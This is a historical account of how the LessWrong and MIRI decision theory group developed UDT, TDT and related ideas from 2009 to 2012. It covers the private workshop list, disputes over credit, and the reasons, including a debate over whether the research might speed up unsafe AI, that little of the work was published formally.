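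Games between different agents were harder still. With a halting oracle, the Prisoner's Dilemma was trivial for two players with the same algorithm and the same payoffs. It was moderately difficult when the algorithms differed, and the group's solutions without an oracle worked only because they favoured one outcome, such as mutual cooperation, from the start. This case led to later work on programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate. When the payoffs also differed, there were several possible bargains and no outcome that both players would obviously favour. A commenter on the halting-oracle post wrote that "we have no foothold at all".

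Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that UDT itself, not just Slepnev's formal models of it, breaks down here. He thought the theory really made sense only for a single agent without logical uncertainty. A UDT agent has an advantage over opponents that update. In a game like chicken, it can bully them or commit to ignoring their threats. But two UDT agents cannot both have this advantage over each other, and the theory does not determine which should give way.

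## How ideas and credit passed between amateurs and staff

The admission that the group had "no foothold" on games with different payoffs appeared in public, under Slepnev's post about halting oracles. But an earlier, unsuccessful attempt at games in that setting took place on the workshop list, whose archive is private. Members tried out ideas on each other by email, and some of these later became comments and posts on LessWrong. Almost everything outsiders know about the emails comes from what members chose to mention or repost.

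### The workshop list

The list was a Google group called "decision-theory-workshop". It was active by April 2010, when Drescher sent it the problem of the agent that simulates its predictor. It may have grown out of a "decision theory mini-workshop" that Dai mentioned in a draft message from about March 2010, saying the Singularity Institute had recently invited him. The name and timing fit, but he didn't mention a mailing list in the message.

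Dai, Nesov, Slepnev and Drescher all wrote to the list, and at least one other forum reader subscribed. Joining was informal. In the spring of 2011, a reader called jimrandomh learned of the list from a remark in a LessWrong thread and asked for a link to the archives. Another reader asked to sign up, and somebody posted the group's address but did not know who ran it and could approve new members. The year before, Slepnev had published his proof-searching agent after requests from jimrandomh and one other reader, in a post that mentioned the list in its first sentence. Jimrandomh had overlooked the list despite this interest, so many others probably had too.

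The list was often quiet. Dai said in the same thread that nobody had written to it for about a month, and shortly afterwards a message from Slepnev "woke it up". The emails covered more than formal results. For example, Dai asked the list whether decision theory had to be a very small part of building a general AI, and later said he had not heard a strong argument that it did.

Because the archive is private, outsiders cannot check who first suggested an idea there, how much Yudkowsky and other institute staff took part, or why the members gave up on some proposals. The delay before an idea became public could be long. The dates below come from *Timeline of decision theory* and the members' own accounts:

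| Idea | Earliest known date | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor | April 2010, on the list | May 2011, by Slepnev | 13 months |
| UDT2 | 2011, on the list | September 2013, by Slepnev | More than 20 months |
| Chicken rule | April 2011, formulated by Nesov | December 2011, by Slepnev | 8 months |

Slepnev wrote all three public accounts, although each idea came from someone else. Dai described UDT2 on the forum himself in January 2014.

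### How Dai's post drew out Yudkowsky's

Before August 2009, forum readers knew timeless decision theory (TDT) mostly from hints. In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one reader complained that people were using the abbreviation as though it referred to something real, when Yudkowsky had not published the theory. The reader asked everyone who used the term, apart from Yudkowsky, what they thought they were talking about. Some of the hints did not mention the theory, and Yudkowsky later explained that TDT was the "hidden background" to his earlier essays on free will and moral responsibility.

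Dai stopped waiting for a full account and published his own theory on 13 August. He then asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't said earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, since this "would have saved people a lot of time". Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* six days after Dai's article. It opens by quoting Dai's question, and Yudkowsky's answer begins "All right, fine".

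He stated the theory in one sentence, then in three, and then listed what he was leaving out. He omitted his argument that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would become a "crippled and inelegant" version of a TDT agent. He also left out some informal experiments he had run in an online chat room, where most people's choices fitted TDT better than CDT or EDT. He meant the article to give readers with enough background the starting ideas they needed to rebuild the theory.

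Drescher proposed metacircular decision theory in a comment on that article. Yudkowsky's reply grew too long for a comment, so by 21 August he had published it as *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Dai's post and the questions that followed had prompted two articles about TDT in eight days.

It is harder to say how much Dai had taken from Yudkowsky. Dai's post drew on the forum's discussions, but his 2006 message had anticipated much of it. He pointed out that Hal Finney, a fellow member of everything-list, had come "pretty close" to some of the ideas behind TDT in a July 2002 message. When Dai visited the institute in 2010, he learned that many people there had been following everything-list for years. Ideas may therefore have passed from Dai's list to the institute before LessWrong existed, although nothing he reported shows that TDT came from the list.

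Dai also used the comments under his post to try out ideas he was unsure about. He imagined two people who each design an AI to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's, with neither AI able to see the other's code. He expected the designers to want their AIs to defect, even if that meant adding a special exception to the decision theory. To avoid such exceptions, he suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted, as if the creator had written down the best output for every possible input.

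Another participant asked what this AI would do in counterfactual mugging if Omega had made its prediction before the creator started programming. Dai deleted one reply because the question still confused him, then agreed that the AI would refuse to pay if its creator followed CDT. Yudkowsky objected to Dai's original assumption, saying that Dai was already treating the two designers' choices as logically linked when he argued that both would defect for the same reason. Dai came to accept that two human players might cooperate, though he still thought it unlikely. He said he was exploring the implications of different ideas, not recommending an AI design.

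### From an email to a post

Slepnev first described his proof-searching agent in an email to the workshop list. He copied the email into a LessWrong comment, and two readers, jimrandomh and Blueberry, asked him to expand it. He published the expanded version in August 2010 as *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

Nesov then pointed out in the comments that the world program could serve as a definition of what the agent wants. Slepnev replied that he had left out this important idea on purpose, because it would have brought the post closer to the work on UDT and ambient decision theory, which he preferred Nesov and Dai to write about themselves. "In matters of ethics and priority, one cannot be too careful", he explained. He also wanted to read their posts because they saw these matters differently from him.

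Nesov said he would write up his remark, and he published a post on constant programs in September and a more general account of preference in October. Slepnev's restraint let Nesov present the idea in his own terms, but it also meant newcomers had to put the theory together from several posts and their comments.

Members helped one another with gaps in their knowledge. Dai had explained his "mathematical intuition" to Slepnev, who decided after some thought that it could not work, because proving anything about it would require too many assumptions about how well it behaved. Dai wondered whether he should have tried harder to learn mathematical logic. He asked Slepnev about Bruno Marchal, a frequent writer on everything-list whose arguments from logic Dai had never been able to follow. Slepnev first answered that the arguments looked like "madness", but that logic was still worth learning.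 After another look, he found the parts he could follow plausible and interesting.

### The chicken rule

Before anyone introduced a halting oracle, members of the workshop list discussed when an agent would be sure to find the intended proofs about its actions. In April 2011, Nesov worked out the chicken rule explicitly: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He was not sure anyone had published a proof that used it.

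In December Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle. Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule gave a much neater result in this setting, and a few days later Slepnev published *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He described the basic idea as "due to Vladimir Nesov and me". Nesov gave the longer history in the comments. Slepnev confirmed it and thanked him, adding that he always worried about appearing to grab priority.

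Nesov had drafted his own post in August 2011 but had not published it. He now planned to rework it to explain the problem more systematically and cover agents without an oracle. He hoped to finish in about a week, but later noted that he had posted it two and a half months late. Without Slepnev's post, the rule might have stayed on the list longer.

The group benefited from publishing the oracle post. Readers corrected a mistake in the proof, and Stiennon and Fallenstein both built on the post in public the following year. Readers also suggested three ways to do without the chicken rule, but Slepnev told them that the list had already discussed all three, and congratulated one reader on "figuring them out so quickly". These readers were evidently capable of contributing, but because the earlier discussion had been private, they had spent their effort on proposals that the members already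 knew to be flawed.

### Giving credit

The group's ideas moved between emails, comments and posts, so the writers had to explain in the text what came from whom. Slepnev began his 2010 post with "a note on credit", hoping "to not offend anyone". He claimed only the particular formalisation. It built on Nesov's ambient control, which built on Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's TDT.

This account of who influenced whom was generous but too simple. Dai's 2006 message predates the forum, and he wrote his 2009 post before Yudkowsky had explained TDT in any detail. Readers also disagreed about what Slepnev's post had formalised. One saw it as a clearer version of Yudkowsky's solution to the problem of free will, and Slepnev agreed that it could be read that way. Another recognised UDT in it but could not see how it formalised TDT.

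Drescher was equally careful about credit. Slepnev published "agent simulates predictor" with Drescher's permission and credited the problem to him. Drescher then commented that he had "distilled" it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar difficulty, which Dai and others had already discussed. Yudkowsky's concession to Nesov and Dai in *Ingredients* was also generous, since their solution belonged to a rival theory.

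After the oracle result, Nesov suggested in an email of 4 January 2012 that the group could now write up its work. Slepnev had published the result under his own name, but he thought Dai and Drescher should be co-authors of the paper too, which would have credited the people whose problems and theories the result drew on.

These habits worked best when the people involved were present to correct each other. They did not prevent the later disagreement over whether Slepnev or Dai invented the number-writing game. Only people with access to the workshop list's archive can check whether either of them first described it there.

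### Fellows and research associates

Yudkowsky was on the institute's staff, while Dai and Slepnev began as outsiders. Other forum readers moved between the two groups. In the summer of 2009, fifteen of them lived and worked together, with the institute's backing, in a large house in Santa Clara, California. By early December the institute was inviting more people to come at any time of year. Its invitation, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, described projects that included research on decision theory and anthropic reasoning, which it listed among the "non-dangerous aspects" of the foundations of AI.

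The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute that February. In a comment on the interview notes, Jasen Murray, who ran the fellowships, added that the fellows had also been "formalizing and Revising Updateless Decision Theory". The fellows were therefore developing a theory that an outsider had devised and published on a forum.

The institute then sought more help from people who worked remotely. In August 2011, MIRI, still called the Singularity Institute, intended to recruit more research associates and hire more researchers to solve open problems in "Friendly AI" theory, the study of how to build safe and beneficial AI. It announced three new associates in *the singularity institute is expanding its research program*. Associates received no salary, but the institute might pay expenses such as travel to conferences where they presented relevant academic work. According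 to a reply under the announcement, the programme supported extra research with "almost no increase" in funding.

Slepnev became an associate on 1 December 2011, less than three weeks before he published the oracle result. A reader congratulated the institute on getting both him and Nesov as "official researchers". Slepnev said that he was not paid and did not want to be, as long as he could support himself by programming. He worked at Google, which let its engineers spend a fifth of their time on side projects, but he said that this time was for Google projects and that he could do decision theory only outside working hours.

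The new title does not seem to have changed what he worked on, since the oracle result came directly out of the earlier discussions with Nesov. He did say he might be more careful from then on, to avoid discrediting the institute by "making stupid math mistakes in public". In the July 2012 newsletter, Muehlhauser (2012) reported that the institute had recruited several more research associates and about a dozen remote researchers since the previous August. Luke Muehlhauser had himself been writing a series on metaethics for LessWrong in 2011. The institute hired him as a researcher and then made him its executive director.

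Staff had no obvious technical advantage over the amateurs. In the spring of 2011, a participant in a forum discussion said that the main difficulty was turning vague problems into precise ones. The participant found this slow and said the institute's people were not "significantly faster". Once a problem was precise, outsiders could solve it very quickly. One forum member had posted two questions on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer each other's research questions, and had a solution to each within an hour.

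### A small clique or an open forum

In May 2011, Slepnev published Drescher's problem as an example of what people on the workshop list were doing. He then asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights such problems needed, "or should we keep working as a small clique?"

One subscriber to the list argued for the forum because email conversations were harder to follow and the clique was "barely active", with gaps of weeks or a month between messages. The subscriber expected the average standard of discussion to fall if anyone could join, but also expected more good contributions overall, which votes would make easy to find. A separate decision theory section would let members with narrow interests ignore everything else. The one advantage the subscriber saw in the list was that the institute did not run it.

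Others had raised that concern earlier in the spring. A forum member said that thinking about theoretical problems on LessWrong had stopped being fun after Yudkowsky's moderation drove away Roko, one of the most prolific technical writers. The member also thought the workshop list had drawn attention away from the forum, because so many people on the list were regular posters. Dai did not understand the first complaint, since he had once been banned from a mailing list without losing interest in its subject, and people could always publish elsewhere.

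Dai was more puzzled that so few people worked on the problems. He considered writing a post called "Drowning in Rationality Problems", but worried that a list of hard questions would scare people away. He himself had started with what he thought was a fun little puzzle that nobody else had noticed. The forum member told him that a list would not motivate people much, but that a concrete story about predictors or memory loss was almost impossible to put down. Another reader admitted to not trying the mathematical problems because a friend, Steve Rayhawk, had not solved them, and it seemed impossible to be cleverer than him.

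Nesov blamed the state of the field. He said it had too few tools for finding manageable problems of the kind a professor could give to "metaphorical grad students", so newcomers had little hope of success or idea of what it would look like. He mentioned that he had just found a way to formalise the role of observations. When another participant asked why he had not told the list, he answered that the idea was "awfully trivial" and that its motivation was hard to explain.

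Muehlhauser was more hopeful. He thought LessWrong had enough very capable readers to make progress if someone brought them up to date and explained which problems remained open. A commenter under the research associates announcement similarly argued against secrecy. The commenter accepted that publishing might speed up the arrival of a dangerous AI, but thought secrecy would do more harm than good if the institute could not find all the necessary insights by itself. Based on the institute's first ten years, the commenter thought it probably could not.

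Slepnev kept publishing. When he became an associate, he wrote that the institute "did not swear me to secrecy" and that he hoped the oracle post would show he was "still a fan of working in the open". He had some reason to think people were reading. One reader had told him in May that his posts on decision theory had persuaded her to stay on LessWrong. She had not studied mathematics seriously for decades and could follow the arguments but not extend them, so she had never commented on his posts before.

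The choice between a list and a forum came up again in 2014, when a new Google group opened to everyone who wanted to take part in technical research on Friendly AI. A reader of *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* asked why a mailing list would be better than LessWrong, and the organiser replied that LessWrong had recently had little discussion of that kind. That November, MIRI launched a separate website for such research, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

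## Why most of the work was never formally published

By the time MIRI opened its research forum in 2014, none of the group's main theories had appeared in a journal. The members had different reasons. Yudkowsky thought a paper mattered less than his other work, Slepnev and Nesov had a gap in their results, and Dai came to worry that the research might do harm. Later critics and colleagues added that the theories were hard to explain and that philosophers were asking a different question.

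### A low priority

In late 2009, a forum reader asked several questions about Yudkowsky's qualifications, including whether he had ever published in a mathematics journal. Another reader said that he had not and that the question was relevant. A critic then dismissed TDT, citing what he called the rule of academic research, "if it's not published, it doesn't count".

Yudkowsky replied that such a rule made him want to walk out on academia entirely. He was happy for others at the institute to write papers, but he thought those working directly on Friendly AI should make it a firm rule not to spend time on appearances. Some academics were willing to discuss a blog post, and he was not sure he lost much by ignoring the rest.

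Nesov thought that formal publication was mostly a bureaucratic step in funding and hiring, and that many informally circulated works had been influential. But he thought readers did need a clear, self-contained explanation, so that they did not have to hunt through scattered notes. Once an author had written one, there would usually be some way to publish it. Dai agreed, and pointed out that one of his cryptographic designs had collected more than eighty citations even though he had posted it only on a mailing list and his homepage.

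Dai also thought Yudkowsky had a reason to care about status that Dai himself did not. Dai needed no outside money, but the institute depended on donors, most of whom could not judge work on decision theory themselves. He called their reliance on credentials "a human approximation to group rationality". Yudkowsky accepted the point but answered that "some things are higher-priority than others", which was why he was writing a book and not a paper on TDT.

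A harsher critic called TDT "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never releases, and complained that it was not even on a web page. This was not quite fair, since *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had been online for months. Yudkowsky had said there that a proper explanation "really takes a mini-book", and had listed starting ideas instead. He told the critic that any philosophically competent reader could rebuild the theory from that list, and that anything more was publicity. He also doubted that a journal article would satisfy such critics. He expected them to ask next which prominent scholars supported him, and then whether the whole field agreed.

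Dai was not satisfied with this answer. The list had given him an intuitive understanding and some ideas for research, but not enough detail to look for flaws. He thought a scientific description should be detailed enough for a reader to find any flaw in the idea. Someone who tried to rebuild a flawed theory from hints would get stuck, with no way to tell whether the mistake was their own or Yudkowsky's. Most people would then give up.

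Yudkowsky replied that he had written the rule for choosing an output as an equation, but that it contained a "black box" he had not finished formalising. He could describe informally how to add logical uncertainty to the causal networks that Pearl had already written up in detail, but he could not do it with Pearl's rigour. He said he could easily have attached Greek letters to his key concepts to look more impressive. He thought the causal decision theorists had done this, and that it had kept them from noticing how much work they had left.

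He plainly gave a paper low priority, but his reply also shows that more time for writing would not have been enough, because he did not have a complete theory. He could still have published a clear account of the incomplete one, as Dai wanted.

Dai had little reason to write papers. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, he recalls that his best ideas came from taking part in mailing lists and forums, and that they brought him some recognition. But he was embarrassed to tell people that his work as an "independent researcher" consisted mostly of commenting on other people's posts.

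### The manuscript that was cut off

Yudkowsky had written far more about TDT than his critics knew. In September 2010 the institute released his 111-page draft, which ended with the words "This manuscript was cut off here" and a bibliography with a single entry. One reader asked whether anybody else agreed that it "sucks bigtime" as an explanation. After about 25 pages this reader skipped ahead to section 14, "The timeless decision procedure", hoping for a formula. Yudkowsky states his rule there in one long sentence, but puts off the formal presentation until he has justified the idea. The reader never found the formal presentation, and asked to be told when Yudkowsky had cut the draft to a dozen pages.

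Slepnev read the whole draft and liked it more. He found it very easy to read and thought it explained some difficult matters well, such as why Pearl's account of causation is useful. He recommended the first half to anyone confused by the subject. But he thought the second half was still raw because it rambled, used science-fiction arguments that would look out of place in a philosophy paper, and made no formal advance on what forum members already knew.

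Others welcomed it. One reader had worried that Yudkowsky had revealed enough of his argument for someone else to publish it first, and was relieved to find so much new material. The same reader asked whether he could get a PhD for it. The reply was that a PhD in computer science usually took about four published papers and a 200-page dissertation, and that it was unclear which department the subject belonged to. It lay somewhere between philosophy, economics, operations research, computer science and statistics.

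Several readers compared the draft with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of warning signs for papers that claim to solve a famous problem. One sign is that the author spends a lot of space on standard material. The reader who had wanted a dozen pages partly defended Yudkowsky, arguing that most people outside philosophy do not think there is a problem to solve, so he had to explain why anyone needed a new theory, though not at such length.

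The comments on the draft support this. One reader could not see why anybody cared about Newcomb's problem. Another offered shoplifting as an everyday version. Merchants open shops only where they expect few people to steal, much as the Predictor fills box B only for people it expects to leave box A alone, so honest customers are in effect taking one box. A third reader replied that people don't steal because they fear the consequences, which CDT can explain. An author writing for economists or computer scientists would have had to win this argument before introducing TDT.

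By June 2011 a tidier version had replaced the draft. It had three more pages of references and no longer ended with the note about being cut off, but the text had hardly changed. In the abstract, Yudkowsky promises that TDT leads to mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but a reader pointed out that he never gets to this result. The reader also found a placeholder for a missing figure and concluded that the manuscript was still a work in progress, although the institute had announced it as complete.

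In 2012, someone replying for the institute said that writing a paper on TDT would take even a skilled philosopher many months, since they would have to decide which points to emphasise and then fit about 200 pages of material into the 20 to 30 a journal would accept.

This was much less of an obstacle for updateless decision theory. Dai had described all of UDT1 in one forum post, and McAllister later set out both UDT1 and UDT1.1 as equations. The forum's habits may have mattered more for these theories. One reader of the TDT draft was writing a separate formal paper that treated decision theories like a compiler's methods for speeding up a program, each with a list of conditions to check before using it. Another participant replied that posting the arguments in their current state, or emailing them to interested people, would be "much more useful". This was sensible advice for people who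 wanted quick progress, but it gave them little reason to finish papers.

### A joint paper that waited for a better result

The group came closest to a joint paper in January 2012, when Nesov suggested writing up the halting-oracle result. The paper was put on hold until someone made enough progress on games between players with different payoffs, but nobody did.

This accounts for the missing joint paper better than the other explanations, because Slepnev and Nesov both wanted to write it and had proofs to put in it. But they could have published a narrower paper. Only a month later, Stiennon wrote out full proofs in arithmetic. In 2014, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* covered games in which programs read each other's code and look for a way to cooperate, without solving bargaining in general.

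### Fear of helping unsafe AI

Dai raised a different concern in early 2012, in the comments on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. "I've mostly stopped working on decision theory", he wrote, because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. (The comments do not carry his full name, but another participant calls the writer "Wei", and a later discussion attributes the argument to Wei Dai.)

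He thought that building a Friendly AI from scratch involved so many unsolved problems that the attempt would almost certainly fail, even if someone completely solved decision theory. The chances would be better once people could run human brains as software (whole-brain emulation) or make humans more intelligent. He therefore considered work on decision theory counterproductive if it made unfriendly AI more likely to come first "by even a small delta", and he wanted to postpone the work.

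Another participant objected that a few people leaving the field would make little difference. Dai answered that the group made up a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI. He thought that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to build practical versions did not seem to have noticed. Publishing a correct theory might remove an obstacle for them.

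The other participant also argued that decision theory could not be separated from the rest of Friendly AI research, because it helped to clarify what beliefs and preferences are. If everyone stopped, the participant said, they would "lose automatically". The participant suggested that researchers could keep working without publishing, but thought the group's existing ideas were too weak to be dangerous and that secrecy could wait. Dai replied that secrets are very hard to keep and that unpublished work would do less good. He thought he might do better to work on strategy and the nature of philosophy.

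Elsewhere, one of Dai's opponents estimated the risk of never solving Friendly AI at about 95 per cent if people worked on it before brain emulation and 97 per cent if they did not. On these estimates, the research was worth doing because it reduced the risk by two percentage points. Another person, who admitted to writing with strong emotion, urged the institute to halt all research until it had reached agreement with Dai and anyone else with reservations.

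Fear of harm explains little of the publication record. Dai stated it in 2012, more than two years after his first post on UDT, and it was an argument against forum posts as much as journal articles. He did not follow it strictly himself, since he posted a problem about bargaining that March and, in June, his list of the problems that had motivated UDT. When someone later asked whether he was worried about "throwing fuel on the fire" by attending a MIRI workshop, he answered that he was human, had conflicting motivations, and was curious where the participants would take decision theory. The institute also disagreed with him, and a reply in the 2012 discussion confirmed that it regarded decision theory as one of the areas of AI research that people should speed up.

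### What philosophers wanted from a paper

Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the group's ideas have had trouble in academic philosophy. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier revision.

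Schwarz thought some of FDT's recommendations were "insane", such as refusing to pay a blackmailer even when paying $1 once would prevent ruin and no similar threat would ever follow. But he acknowledged that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He did not treat his own view as a reason to reject the paper, noting that he is rarely convinced by arguments in published papers.

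He judged it by four standards instead. A paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first. Several of his complaints concern problems that the group had been discussing since 2009:

- **What the agent supposes.** In some passages, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if the agent took one box. In others, they ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If box B is visibly empty, the ordinary answer to the first question is that the agent would get nothing. Schwarz advised them to use only the second question.
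- **Impossible suppositions.** Supposing that FDT recommends something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in proofs by contradiction mathematicians accept everything that follows from one. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars.
- **General arguments for the theory.** Decision theorists support their theories with representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a theorem for CDT by the philosopher James Joyce could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubted this, because the theorem requires probabilities that remain coherent, and supposing a mathematical falsehood probably makes them incoherent.
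- **The claim that FDT agents do better.** Someone who has already received a blackmail threat does better by paying, so the claim depends on how one measures success.

Schwarz also invented a case in which agents who follow FDT seem to do worse over their whole lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values his own existence highly. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he has them, and his life is much worse than it would be under CDT. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. An agent that cares about its twin will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one that is proud enough will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

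The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves made a milder criticism in an interview. She said that nobody had written up TDT and its successors precisely enough to tell whether they were real competitors to the established theories or "just some intriguing ideas" that might lead to one.

When asked about this remark, a MIRI researcher suggested that MIRI wanted to know which decision theory would have good results if someone built an intelligent agent that used it, and that academic decision theorists were not much interested in that question. The researcher was not persuaded by Schwarz's arguments against FDT, but thought his complaints about the paper's treatment of earlier philosophy were probably "completely legitimate".

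Another participant, who was sympathetic to CDT, explained the difference more exactly. Philosophers mostly want a criterion for what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers mostly want a procedure that a machine can follow. A philosopher may hold that an action is rational only if it causes the best results, and still advise against building a machine that always tries to act that way. In Newcomb's problem, building a machine that takes one box causes better results, as long as the Predictor has not yet examined it. People who disagree about which choice is rational in that problem may therefore want to build the same AI.

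A defender of FDT replied that the two questions were the same and that philosophy already had a place for MIRI's approach. David Gauthier had argued in 1986 that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if no other disposition can be expected to yield more utility, and other philosophers had since developed similar "success-first" theories. According to the defender, the FDT paper failed to connect with that work because its authors were AI researchers who did not know the philosophical literature well. The defender added that MIRI was not very good at talking to philosophers and had too many competing priorities to put much effort into it, which is partly the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2009.

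Schwarz was judging a paper written years after the group's main work, so his report shows what the earlier theories would have faced at a philosophy journal but doesn't explain why the group held back from publishing them. Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript would have had trouble with at least two of the four standards, since it was unfinished and readers complained that it was hard to follow.

### Paying others to write

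In 2012 the institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs a $20,000 grant to write an introductory paper on TDT. Muehlhauser cited the grant on the forum as an example of how donations could buy research by skilled academics. The paper was supposed to appear in a journal from a set list.

Some readers thought the price was high. One supporter answered that $20,000 was a lot if the institute only wanted articles in peer-reviewed journals, but that if it wanted philosophers to take notice, a single paper by someone as respected as Briggs would do more than dozens by other people. Others worried about the condition, because no author can guarantee that a paper will pass peer review, which can take years. One reader proposed a public prize instead, which might attract authors from several disciplines.

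Another person asked what would happen if Briggs decided the theory did not work. Muehlhauser replied that a critical paper would also be useful, because anyone who stated the argument clearly enough to attack it properly would have done "at least half our work".

The paper does not seem to have been published. A March 2016 copy of Briggs's CV lists about twenty publications, including a 2014 encyclopedia article on expected utility theory, and two research grants from 2013 to 2015, one for a project called "Decision Theory in Crisis". It does not list the institute's grant or a paper on TDT, published or forthcoming. Since Briggs was still working on decision theory, the omission is fairly strong evidence that no paper had appeared by then. The CV does not show whether Briggs finished a draft or whether a journal rejected one.

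The institute also tried a cheaper approach, advertising for someone to help finish Muehlhauser's decision theory FAQ. The first task was to explain each puzzle related to Newcomb's problem and show how EDT, CDT and TDT handle it. The pay started at $15 an hour for at least 20 hours a week. One reader whom others had hoped to recruit considered the job, but could not spend that much time explaining decision theory while also "trying to make something new work". The FAQ came out on LessWrong in 2013.

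### The papers that did appear

Most of the formal papers came from MIRI's staff after 2012. They took over several of the group's ideas:

| Year | Paper | What comes from 2009 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | Programs that cooperate by proof search, and a result by Slepnev |
| 2015 | *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | Choosing a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, and the need for logical counterfactuals |
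| 2015 | *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning*, by Soares and Fallenstein | The graph-based approach of TDT and the proof-based approach of Slepnev and Nesov |
| 2017 | *Functional Decision Theory* | The central rule of TDT, combined with ideas from UDT |

In 2017 MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in favour of FDT. Soares wrote it with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. Its main idea, that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, is the central rule of TDT and dates from 2009.

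Levinstein and Soares did not solve the problem that Yudkowsky had described as a black box. They noted that a full version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and a way to tell when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same. The journal accepted the paper anyway, so this gap did not make the work unpublishable in philosophy. Two-boxers still had not accepted the group's view; the change was that a philosopher had helped to write the paper.
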